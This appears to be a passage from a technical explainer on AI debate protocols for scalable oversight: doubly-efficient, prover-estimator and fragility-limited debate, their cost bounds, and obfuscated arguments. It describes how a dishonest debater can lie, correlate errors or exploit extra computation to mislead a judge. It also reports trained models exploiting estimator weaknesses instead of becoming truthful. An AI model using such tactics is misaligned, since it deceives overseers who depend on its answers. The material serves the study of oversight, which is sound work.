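Carrying out the whole procedure can take a huge amount of work. Suppose a claim rests on q subclaims, each of those rests on q more, and so on for d levels. The argument then has q^d claims at the bottom, which is one million when q = 10 and d = 6. In a recursive debate, Alice would write ten subclaims in each of six rounds, or 60 in total. In doubly-efficient debate, she has to write all one million, and Bob has to check them, even though the judge looks at only one.

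The next table assumes that an AI can write or check 1,000 claims for $1.

| Levels | Claims in a recursive debate | Claims in the full argument | Cost of the full argument to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 1,000 | $1 |
| 6 | 60 | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 9 | 90 | 1,000,000,000 | $1 million |
| 12 | 120 | 1,000,000,000,000 | $1 billion |

A company might accept a cost of $1,000 for one important decision, but training a model on 100,000 such debates would cost each side $100 million. The expense also continues after training, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the debaters keep debating when people use the model, and that users trust an answer if the critic finds no flaw. People then judge debates only during training, but the debaters have to write and check a full argument for every answer.

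Li and colleagues consider this much computation infeasible in most cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the loss of recursion "a significant sacrifice". In their code review example, the AI that wrote the code would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance, instead of explaining only the parts that the reviewer disputes. Both groups designed protocols meant to avoid writing out the whole argument, but the amount of computation that it requires doesn't depend on which protocol is better.

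The full argument can also be much longer than the reasoning an AI uses to reach its answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned a shortcut from its training data. The model might reach its answer in only a few steps, while an explanation that people could check might be as long as the data itself. The T log T bound is then useless in practice, because T counts the steps in that explanation.

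The post also shows why a simple compromise fails. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and explaining each step to a person takes another 1,000, so a complete explanation has a million steps. To save work, Alice could write only her own 1,000 steps, let Bob dispute one, and then explain that one in full, for a total of 2,000. But if Alice fills her transcript with claims that neither side can settle directly, Bob doesn't know which to dispute. He has to work through the explanations of all 1,000, which again takes a million steps.

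### How little the judge has to read

The judge can have very little work to do even when the debaters have a great deal. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies the judge's work separately. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single 0s or 1s) that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of reaching the right verdict. This is a different measure from the number of human opinions.

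One of their results concerns circuits, networks of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Suppose a circuit with s gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads:

- Bob's message, which takes log₂ s bits
- the output that Alice wrote for that gate, which is one bit
- the gate's two inputs, which are two bits

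The judge therefore reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Alice has to evaluate the entire circuit, and so does Bob if he wants to be sure of finding an error. The last column assumes a computer that evaluates a billion gates per second.

| Gates in the circuit | Bits the judge reads | Time to evaluate the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | 13 | 1 microsecond |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 23 | 1 millisecond |
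| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 43 | 18 minutes |
| 2⁸⁰ | 83 | 38 million years |

Between the last two rows, the judge's reading roughly doubles, while the debaters' work grows by a factor of about a trillion.

The paper's main theorem covers much harder problems. For a question n bits long, a judge who reads on the order of log n bits can settle any problem in PSPACE, the same class as in the 2018 debate. The debaters first hold a debate of the 2018 kind. Normally the judge would have to read it and work out who won, but here Alice writes out that calculation too, gate by gate. Bob points to a gate with an error, and the judge checks only that gate.

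For a question a million bits long, Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the judge reads around 20 bits, ignoring constant factors. This is close to the minimum for any problem whose answer can depend on every bit of the question, and letting the judge choose bits at random wouldn't reduce that minimum by much. If working out the winner takes a circuit with a trillion gates, the method above requires the judge to read 43 bits. A person could easily read either amount.

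But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computation, and the definition of query complexity doesn't limit the length of the debate. A protocol can therefore have very low query complexity even if no honest debater has enough computation to take part. In the 2018 example about counting primes, the new method would reduce the judge's work to reading a few dozen bits, but Bob would still need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps to work out which half of the range Alice had miscounted. The researchers list as an open problem whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters' computation is limited.

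## Prover-estimator debate: answering with probabilities

Doubly-efficient debate stops obfuscated arguments by making the debaters write everything out, even though the judge reads almost none of it. Prover-estimator debate tries to avoid that work. The debaters again split a claim into subclaims and follow only one of them, but the critic now only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of which one is false.

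Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the prover-estimator debate protocol in June 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities.

### One round

Suppose Alice claims that a bridge can carry a 40-ton truck, and Bob has put the chance that she is right at 60%. Under the corrected rules, the next round goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether 60% is too low, too high or about right. She says it is too low.
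2. She splits the claim into three subclaims: that a load test, a computer model and an inspection each show the bridge is strong enough. Her claim counts as true if at least two of them are true.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers. Suppose he gives each subclaim a 90% chance, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are true is then 97.2%.
4. Bob has now given two estimates for the same claim, 60% and 97.2%, and Alice predicted the direction of the difference. On average she gains 0.372, multiplied by a weight for that round, and Bob loses the same amount. If she had said that 60% was too high, she would have lost 0.372 instead.
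5. Alice picks the subclaim she thinks Bob has misjudged most, such as the inspection, and the next round starts from his 90%.

After the last split, the judge rules on a single small claim. If the claim is true and Alice said that Bob's 90% was too low, she gains 0.1. At this point, a copy of Alice that knows nothing about the debate must also provide the underlying evidence, so Alice can't tailor it to the dispute. Cross-examination used copies in a similar way.

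Bob can therefore lose points by contradicting himself or by disagreeing with the judge, but he never has to name an error.

### Why the rewards grow

Each round's weight is ρ times the previous round's, where ρ describes the stability of the argument. If each subclaim's estimate is off by at most ε, the estimate for the main claim can be off by at most ρ × ε. When ρ is low, small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the main estimate.

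Suppose ρ is 4, the debate has five splits, and Alice is defending a true claim. At the start, she earns 1/4096 of a point if Bob agrees with her. Bob can deny her that by giving her claim a 0% chance, but then he has to keep his later estimates consistent with the lie:

| Stage | Weight | Bob's smallest possible error after this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Opening estimate | 1/4096 | 100% |
| First split | 1/1024 | 25% |
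| Second split | 1/256 | 6.3% |
| Third split | 1/64 | 1.6% |
| Fourth split | 1/16 | 0.4% |
| Fifth split | 1/4 | 0.1% |
| Judge's ruling | 1 | – |

To make the main claim look false, Bob has to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about one of the subclaims. Alice picks that one, and he then has to be wrong by at least 6.25 points about one of its subclaims. By the end his error can be as small as 1/1024, but the judge's ruling has a weight of 1, so he loses 1/1024 of a point. If he starts telling the truth earlier, he loses at least as much from the contradiction, so he gives up at least 1/1024 of a point to save 1/4096.

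### Spreading doubt over an obfuscated argument

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the code for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are.

Suppose a dishonest Alice splits the claim that the function works into ten subclaims, one for each part of the code. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to guess which subclaim to attack, and nine times out of ten he would pick a true one.

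Now he can give the main claim a 0% chance and say that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be false. Every subclaim then gets a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his first estimate. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If the judge rules on it next, she gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that it is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false. Her average gain is zero, and saying "too high" doesn't help her either.

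With q subclaims, Bob puts a 1/q chance of error on each. If Alice splits her chosen subclaim in the same way, his doubt about each new piece falls to about 1/q². The same approach works for the false claim that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob runs the fast test, learns that the number has factors, and spreads his doubt over the ranges where they could be, without having to find them.

### The two guarantees

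The main theorem compares Alice's reward for honesty with what she can get otherwise. Let d be the number of splits and n the length of the question in bits. Bob's estimates can be imperfect, and η is the extra reward Alice may get as a result.

- **Completeness.** Suppose an honest Alice knows the answer to every subclaim she uses, and her arguments are stable, each with at most a fraction γ of questions as exceptions. On at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, her expected payoff is then at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computation he has.
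- **Soundness.** For every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly. The size of Bob's strategy is on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² steps, and each step may call Alice's own strategy.

In the example with ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/4096 per question. If she lies on a fifth of the questions, Bob can limit her to 0.8/4096 plus η. Honesty earns her more as long as η is smaller than 0.2/4096.

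Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive a result about training from this. Suppose Alice settles on the strategy that gives her the highest payoff after Bob has adapted to it. She then answers more than 95% of questions correctly if η is 1% of the honest payoff. But in the example, this requires that honest, stable arguments exist for all but about one question in 400,000. The condition is so strict because Alice's payoff for honesty is only 1/4096 per question, and she can lose far more on a single question that lacks such an argument.

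Soundness holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with lying on particular ones. Developers can tell if training has failed, though, because honest Alice's average payoff stays below the known threshold if she can't find stable arguments that she knows how to defend.

### Building the estimator from the prover

When neither debater knows where the flaw is, it is enough for Bob to doubt each claim equally. But Alice sometimes knows more than she admits. In a 2020 recipe for obfuscated arguments, she asserts that some statement A is true and that A implies her false conclusion. Exactly one of these assertions is false, and Bob gives each a 50% chance of being true. If Alice knows which one is true, she can say that 50% is too low for it and gain half a point every time.

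Bob defends himself by running Alice's strategy on trial estimates and seeing which assertion it picks. If it reliably picks the true one, Bob can learn from its choice and raise his estimate for that assertion. If he can't learn anything from its choices, Alice can't gain an advantage from them.

The proof turns this into a general procedure:

1. Start with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. With q subclaims, there are 2^q combinations.
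2. Look for a way of using Alice's strategy that tells Bob's estimates apart from the true answers by more than a small margin, δ, on average.
3. If there is one, move Bob's estimates a little in the direction it indicates, and go back to step 2.
4. Stop when there is none. Alice can no longer tell Bob's estimates from the truth well enough to earn more than a small reward.

Computer scientists call the final estimates "indistinguishable" from the truth. The estimates may be badly wrong about a particular subclaim, but Alice can't exploit errors she can't detect. The procedure needs at most 9 × 2^q/δ² corrections, no matter how hard the subclaims are to settle.

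However, nobody can run this procedure on hard problems, because step 2 compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, which could take exponentially long to compute. The theorem therefore proves that a good enough Bob exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find him.

The Bob it describes also works only against one particular Alice. Li and colleagues point out that his winning strategy can depend on hers in complicated ways, which makes training less stable. They designed a later protocol that limits how fragile arguments may be, and in it the critic's best strategy doesn't depend on the opponent. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her.

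### Why honest provers need stable arguments

Suppose an honest Alice makes a claim that requires 20 subclaims to all be true. Bob can give the claim a 0% chance and each subclaim a 95% chance by saying that exactly one subclaim is false. His estimates are consistent, and he is off by only five percentage points on each subclaim. After five such splits, his error is one in 3.2 million. With the weights for ρ = 4, he saves 1/4096 of a point at the start and loses only about 1/780 of that at the end.

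Bob used this same defense against the obfuscated argument, but here he is the dishonest side. Alice earns almost nothing even though she knows that all 20 subclaims are true.

If the rules set ρ to 20 to suit her argument, an honest prover's guaranteed payoff would be one in 64 million, which is hard to detect in training. The estimator would also have to be vastly larger, because η has to be smaller than that payoff.

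Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. The soundness guarantee holds even if Alice's arguments are unstable, so she can't gain by lying with a fragile argument. But when she has no stable argument for a true answer, she may not gain by being honest either, and the debate can't be used to teach her that answer.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They don't know whether most important questions fall neatly into one of these two groups. Even when a stable argument exists, Alice may not know how to defend it. Irving notes that rewriting a problem algebraically can create a lot of independent evidence for the answer, but this doesn't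 help if Alice can't answer the new subclaims.

### What the first version got wrong

In the first version, an argument was stable if errors shrank from the subclaims to the main claim. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. The bridge argument seems to meet this condition, since three estimates of 90% gave 97.2% for the main claim.

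But that calculation assumes that Bob's errors are independent, and a dishonest Bob can correlate them. He can say there is a 90% chance that all three subclaims are true and a 10% chance that all three are false. Each subclaim still gets 90%, but now the main claim gets 90% too. If Bob can combine errors like this, no argument can guarantee that they shrink, because he can pick any subclaims that would overturn the main claim if they were all false and say that they fail together.

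The corrected version lets errors grow by at most a factor of ρ at each split, where ρ ≥ 1. This limit has to hold for every way of combining the errors. The weights grow by the same factor, so a dishonest Bob can't reduce his penalty by spreading his errors more thinly.

### Correlated evidence

The first version also included a method for making arguments stable by collecting many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a 2026 post published without specialist review, examines what happens when the evidence only looks independent.

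Suppose there are 11 sources, each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if all 11 rely on the same flawed dataset and fail together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more sources doesn't help. Checking any one source would show the same 10% error rate in both cases.

Even a weak correlation between sources' errors limits how much more evidence can help. If the correlation between any two sources' errors is 0.01, then 100 sources are worth about 50 independent ones, 10,000 are worth about 99, and no number of sources is worth more than 100.

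A blind spot that affects a bare majority of the sources can be worse than one shared by all of them, which the post presents as the worst case. If six of the 11 sources fail together, and a different six each time, the majority can be wrong 18% of the time even though each source is wrong only 10% of the time.

This objection to the majority-vote method is sound, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already said that a judge's answers can't establish independence. It doesn't undermine the corrected theorem, because the new definition of ρ covers every possible correlation. For 11 true subclaims and a majority vote, ρ is about 1.8, which allows for exactly that 18%. But the corrected theorem guarantees less. More evidence can limit how fast errors grow, but it can't eliminate them.

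Human judges can also share blind spots. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner imagined judges who rate every claim with a negative tone as improbable. Alice could word her subclaims so that the judges' answers contradicted each other, and Bob would lose whether he disagreed with the judges or contradicted himself. Irving replied that such biases can cause errors even without a debate, since the judges would still reach wrong answers if they went through every subclaim themselves.

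### How much is "comparable" effort?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an honest debater can win with computational efficiency comparable to the opponent's. In the theorem, this means that Bob's effort is a multiple of Alice's, which can be huge but doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are. This is an achievement, because Bob no longer has to factor RSA-2048 to answer the claim that it is prime.

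Take q = 5, d = 5, ρ = 4 and η = 1/4096. Leaving out the unknown constant factor, the size of Bob's strategy is n times

5 × 2¹⁵ × 5² × 4096² ≈ 7 × 10¹³

A 1,000-word question is roughly 50,000 bits long, which brings the total to more than 10¹⁸ steps. If each step calls Alice's strategy once, Bob would need about a century at a billion calls per second.

Even η = 1/4096 is too large for a useful guarantee, because a prover who always lies might still earn as much as an honest one. Guaranteeing 95% correct answers requires an η 100 times smaller, which makes Bob's strategy 10,000 times larger.

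The argument in this example has only 5⁵ = 3,125 claims at the bottom, so writing them all out, as in doubly-efficient debate, would take far less work. The next table compares the two methods for larger arguments, with η equal to the honest payoff and constant factors left out.

| Subclaims per split (q) | ρ | Splits (d) | Bound on Bob's steps, divided by n | Claims in the full argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
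| 5 | 4 | 5 | 7 × 10¹³ | 3,125 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 1 × 10³³ | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 2 | 60 | 2 × 10⁵⁰ | 1 × 10⁶⁰ |

Each extra level of splitting multiplies the size of the full argument by q and the bound by somewhat more than ρ², so the protocol can have an advantage for deep arguments only if ρ² is less than q. But q also has to stay small, because Bob has to give a probability for every combination of answers. This puts a factor of 2^(3q) in the bound, which multiplies it by eight for each additional subclaim.

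These figures are upper limits from a proof that has to work against every possible prover. A trained estimator might need far less, much as people estimate probabilities without considering every combination of events, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The protocol could also reduce the number of debates needed for training. If Bob guessed at random in an ordinary recursive debate with five splits and ten subclaims per split, he would find a single hidden flaw in one debate out of 100,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ^d debates for a useful training signal, where d is the number of splits. With five splits and a ρ of 2, that is 32 debates.

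### A dishonest prover with more computation

The two sides get different protection. An honest prover who knows the answers to her subclaims can get the guaranteed payoff against an estimator of any size, so there is an absolute bound on the work she needs to do. An honest estimator's work is bounded only relative to the prover's, because the theorem measures it in calls to the prover's strategy, and each call takes as much computation as the prover uses to make a move.

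Suppose Alice spends $1,000 on computation for each move and Bob has $10 for the whole debate. He can't run her strategy even once, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. In the example with two assertions, Alice could use her extra computation to work out which one is true, while Bob could only estimate 50%. If she then split the true assertion in the same way, and kept doing so, Bob's error would halve each time. After five splits she would gain 1/32 of a point, 128 times the 1/4096 an honest prover is guaranteed. Even with a judge who never made a mistake, Bob would lose because he lacked the computation to find out what Alice knew.

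Irving accepts this limit. A reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that Alice and Bob should be the same model or similar models, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the information she was given. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, each call takes Bob about as much compute as a move takes Alice. Both copies also start with the same knowledge and rules of thumb, so Bob may be able to predict what Alice would pick without running her strategy many times. A developer who trains both models can enforce this equality, but it has to cover more than the models. If Alice gets a search engine, or can draft 1,000 answers and keep the best one, Bob needs the same. Outside training, when one company's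 AI checks the work of another's, there may be no one who can guarantee this equality.

Equal budgets still don't meet the theorem's conditions, because the theorem allows Bob trillions of calls for each of Alice's moves. The argument for using two copies therefore depends partly on the hope that a trained Bob needs far fewer calls.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem in practice. Barnes also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading.

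In Barnes's view, completeness was always the missing guarantee, because judges could keep soundness by ignoring every suspicious argument. Prover-estimator debate protects honest arguments only if they are stable, and Barnes doesn't think the protocol solves the original examples.

Barnes sees two possible solutions to this problem. One is that obfuscation turns out to be rare. Dishonest debaters may find it hard to build obfuscated arguments for most claims, or honest debaters may usually have a short, stable argument available. The people in the 2019 experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. But Barnes thinks counterexamples are easy to find, and mentions Christiano's example of an AI that learns to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. It may know what a sentence means without having any argument a person could check.

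The other is a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would have known where to look for a flaw. Mathematicians can often reject a proposed proof step quickly because they understand the concepts involved, but nobody can tell by looking at a range of numbers that it contains a factor of RSA-2048. Such a protocol would let judges trust some honest arguments that are both long and fragile.

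Irving replied that he agreed. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already written that their work doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Irving wanted more debates between people and more sets of test questions designed to provoke obfuscation, because later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes asked for well-trained judges and a standard of reaching the right answer almost every time, rather than just beating a baseline.

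In a discussion with Irving about such experiments, Jacob Pfau proposed one way to find out how common stable arguments are. Two debaters argue over whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses a certain other theorem. They can see the proof, but the judge can't. Since the dishonest side can offer a different valid proof, the honest side has to argue about which one a textbook would naturally use. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

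### A first test with trained models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to play the prover and the estimator. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. Larger language models replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator at every training step and the prover at every fifth, in line with the advice to let Bob adapt first.

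The models adopted strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or made the debate uninformative, and they didn't become reliably truthful. Guan and Hou conclude that models may not learn to be honest even when the rules make honesty the best strategy.

The experiment is a warning about training, but it provides little evidence about stronger models. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained it to match the judge's answers, whereas the theorem's Bob minimizes the prover's reward. Using two copies of the same model gave the debaters equal computation, but the model may have been too small to split a long passage into sensible subclaims or estimate their probabilities.

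## Debate with a limit on fragile arguments

In prover-estimator debate, the probability estimates Bob has to make depend on Alice's strategy. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, in which Bob only has to pick one of Alice's subclaims at random. Random checks work well only when an argument is robust, so the rules also let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile.

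### The protocol

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, for example that a claim is true if most of the relevant papers support it. They also set a limit on fragility, ρ, and the number of rounds, d. Alice states her answer to the question, and each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice splits her current claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true. If her answers don't support her claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
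2. Bob calculates how fragile the argument is. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that he calculates from the structure of the argument. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

After the last round, the judge rules on the one remaining subclaim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer.

Bob never has to know which subclaims are false. In the 2018 debate he did, and obfuscated arguments took advantage of that.

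### Checking a majority

Suppose an AI research agent says that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject support it. Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers do. If most papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of picking one she is wrong about.

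If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single error overturns the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

For a majority vote, ρ is the number of supporting papers divided by the number of errors needed to overturn the result. Bob's chance of picking an error is then at least 1/ρ. The last row shows an argument in which every step must hold, such as a mathematical proof.

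| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Bob's chance of picking an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 papers agree | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 of 99 papers agree | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 of 99 papers agree | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 99 steps, all necessary | 1 | 99 | 1% |

If two-thirds of a very large number of papers support a claim, Alice has to be wrong about a sixth of all the papers for the majority to disappear. That is a quarter of the supporting papers, so ρ is 4.

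### Fractional block sensitivity

In a majority vote, every paper counts the same. To measure fragility for any rule, Li and colleagues use a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A block is a set of subclaims, and it is sensitive if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would overturn her claim. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim weigh at most 1 in total. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

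maximize Σ w_B, where the weights of the blocks containing subclaim i add up to at most 1, for every i

This is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Bob solves a companion problem, called the dual, which puts weights on the subclaims instead:

minimize Σ tᵢ, where the weights tᵢ of the subclaims in B add up to at least 1, for every sensitive block B

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes these as a packing problem and a hitting problem, and notes that they always have the same answer, which here is the argument's ρ. Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, so every sensitive block has at least a 1/ρ chance of containing his choice. The packing problem gives a liar's best plan for hiding errors. She picks a block B at random, with probability proportional to its weight w_B, and lies about everything in it, so no subclaim has more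 than a 1/ρ chance of being false.

The calculation matters when some subclaims are more important than others. Suppose the parties agree that a drug is acceptable if it passes a safety test and at least two of three trials show that it works. Alice says the drug passed the safety test and all three trials succeeded. Her conclusion is false if she is wrong about the safety test or about any two trials. The smallest possible weights are 1 for the safety test and ½ for each trial, which add up to 2.5. Bob therefore picks the safety test 40% of the time and each trial 20% of the time. Whether Alice lied about the safety test or about two trials, he has a 40% chance of picking a lie. If he picked all four subclaims with equal probability, he would have only a 25% chance of picking a lie about the safety test.

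The single-AI method of Chen and colleagues, which also relies on spot checks, treats every answer as equally important, so it doesn't make this adjustment. It also requires the parties to fix the whole computation at the beginning, whereas in debate Alice can develop her argument as she goes.

When an argument is too fragile, Bob can prove that it is without settling any of the subclaims. If the limit is 4 and Alice relies on 50 of 99 papers, Bob can name five of the 50 and point out that an error about any one of them would overturn the majority. Each of the five is a sensitive block with a weight of 1, so the total is at least 5, which is over the limit. The judge can confirm this by counting, so a dishonest Bob can't win by calling a robust argument fragile.

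Computer scientists had studied the same quantity for other reasons. Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, credit Tal and, independently, Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan with introducing it. The quantity is closely related to the number of random checks needed to verify an untrusted proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that it is exactly the stability measure in the corrected version of prover-estimator debate.

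### How a lie reaches the judge

If Alice's claim is false at the start of a round, correct answers in that round would contradict it, so some of her answers must be false too. Correcting exactly those answers would overturn her claim, so they form a sensitive block. Bob's choice falls in that block with probability at least 1/ρ. If it does, Alice must defend a false answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies.

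After d rounds, the chance that Alice is still defending a false answer, or has already lost, is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the judge catches a lie with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024.

An honest Alice whose arguments stay within the limit wins every time, so the parties can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses even once. Repeating it about 4,700 times catches a lie with 99% probability. Reducing a liar's chance of going undetected to 1/n, where n is the length of the question in bits, takes roughly ρ^d × ln n debates. For a question of 1,000 words, or about 50,000 bits, this is about 11,000 debates.

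If every claim has 99 subclaims, the full argument after five rounds has 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, end points. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice would have to write out all of them. At $1 per 1,000 claims, that costs each side $9.5 million. In 4,700 of the new debates, each with five rounds of 99 subclaims, Alice answers about 2.3 million subclaims, which costs about $2,300.

However, the judge has to answer 4,700 questions instead of one, which costs $23,500 at $5 each. If Bob could predict the judge's answers, he might avoid most of this expense by practicing against a copy of Alice and showing the judge only a debate that Alice loses.

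The savings shrink quickly as arguments become deeper or more fragile:

| Rounds | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 | ρ = 10 | End points with 99 subclaims per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 100,000 | 9.5 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 million | 10 billion | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 20 | 1 million | 1 trillion | 10²⁰ | 8 × 10³⁹ |

Even at ρ = 4, a 20-round argument requires about a trillion debates. Li and colleagues describe choosing ρ as a trade-off between allowing fragile arguments and limiting the computation needed to check them.

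### A challenger who doesn't need to keep up

In prover-estimator debate, Alice could gain an advantage by using much more computation than Bob. In the new protocol, using more computation to decide where to put her false answers doesn't improve her odds. Bob picks an answer at random, and unless Alice can predict his random numbers, every set of false answers that supports a false conclusion has at least a 1/ρ chance of containing his pick.

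The number of rounds, the number of subclaims per round and the limit ρ determine how much work Bob has to do. This is an absolute burden bound because it doesn't depend on Alice's budget. It is also far smaller than the theoretical bound for prover-estimator debate, which exceeded 10¹⁸ steps even for five rounds with five subclaims each. For an argument of that size, Bob here takes part in a few thousand debates and solves five small linear programs in each, though checking every end point would still take less work.

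Bob must be able to calculate his probabilities. An argument with q subclaims has up to 2^q blocks, which is about a million for 20 subclaims and 6 × 10²⁹ for 99. Nobody could list 6 × 10²⁹ blocks, so a large argument needs a rule that lets Bob calculate the probabilities without listing every block. A majority vote is such a rule, because Bob can give every supporting paper the same probability.

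The parties must also be able to tell whether Alice has split her claim properly. If she leaves out 40 papers that contradict her, her conclusion can be false even if every answer she gives about the others is true. Li and colleagues assume that the agreed rule rejects such splits and that people can easily verify that it does. The rule may also reject some valid splits that are hard to verify, in which case Alice has to find another argument.

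### Honesty as a dominant strategy

A strategy is dominant if it is a player's best choice whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice with a sufficiently robust argument wins every debate against any Bob. A Bob who follows the protocol catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d against any Alice, and almost certainly catches one after enough debates. A Bob who happened to know where the error was would do better in a single debate by going straight to it, but this would gain him almost nothing over thousands of debates.

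This guarantee covers each question separately, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate, so Alice can't get away with lying about a few carefully chosen questions.

Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable. This is plausible, but their proofs are about the rules, not training. Lechner and colleagues object that debate theory has largely ignored that debate is a training method, and has analyzed only the game between the debaters for a known judge. The reward for honesty is also small. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, a liar can win 1,023 debates out of 1,024, so a model would need many debates to learn that lying is a mistake.

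### True claims that lose

Suppose the limit is 4 and exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. Alice is right that a majority supports it, but ρ is 50, so she loses. If only 49 papers support it and she correctly says there is no majority, she relies on the other 50, and ρ is again 50. In both cases, she can't defend the true answer this way. A loss for fragility therefore shows only that Alice had no acceptable argument for her answer, not that the answer was false.

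Li and colleagues consider the limit natural for questions of human judgment. If people's opinions about individual papers are imprecise, there is good reason to doubt a conclusion that depends on every one of those opinions, such as one backed by a majority of 50 to 49. But dependence on every step is a poor reason to reject a mathematical proof, because people or computers can check each step with near certainty.

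A fragile argument can still pass if Alice divides it into small enough pieces. A claim that depends on four subclaims all being true has a ρ of 4, which is within the limit. Five rounds of such splits cover a proof with 1,024 necessary steps. But a lie about one step may appear in only one debate out of 1,024, so checking every step would take no more work than finding the lie through debate. A proof with a million steps would take ten rounds and about a million debates.

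The number of rounds needs a limit too. To defend the claim that RSA-2048 is prime, Alice could split the range of possible factors in half each round. The claim that neither half contains a factor has a ρ of only 2, but she would need about 1,000 rounds to get down to single numbers. If the rules allow 20, she ends with a range far too large for the judge to check.

Barnes anticipated this trade-off in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate. Barnes wrote that an argument has to be both stable and compact, and that more of one can make up for less of the other. The important measure is how quickly a debate produces evidence about which side is lying.

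Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against a judge's random mistakes but not against a false step in a proof, because Bob still has to pick that step before anyone can ask several people about it. Chen and colleagues also call for research on which realistic tasks are robust enough. Neither their paper nor Li and colleagues' paper measures this.

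### When an honest debater makes mistakes

The guarantee for an honest Alice assumes that she can answer every subclaim correctly. She must give a verdict on all 99 papers, although Bob will follow up on only one. She can be unsure about some of them, because in a majority vote Bob picks only from the papers that she says support her. If 80 papers support her claim but she is sure of only 66, she can concede the rest. This raises ρ from 2.6 to 3.9, still below 4.

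Alice has less room for mistakes about the papers she relies on. Suppose that with ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest Alice answers 1% of the final questions wrong. She loses about 1% of her debates, or 47 out of 4,700, so the parties can no longer reject an answer after a single loss. A skilled liar with the same error rate loses about 1.1%, so the parties would need on the order of 100,000 debates, instead of a few thousand, to tell the two apart reliably.

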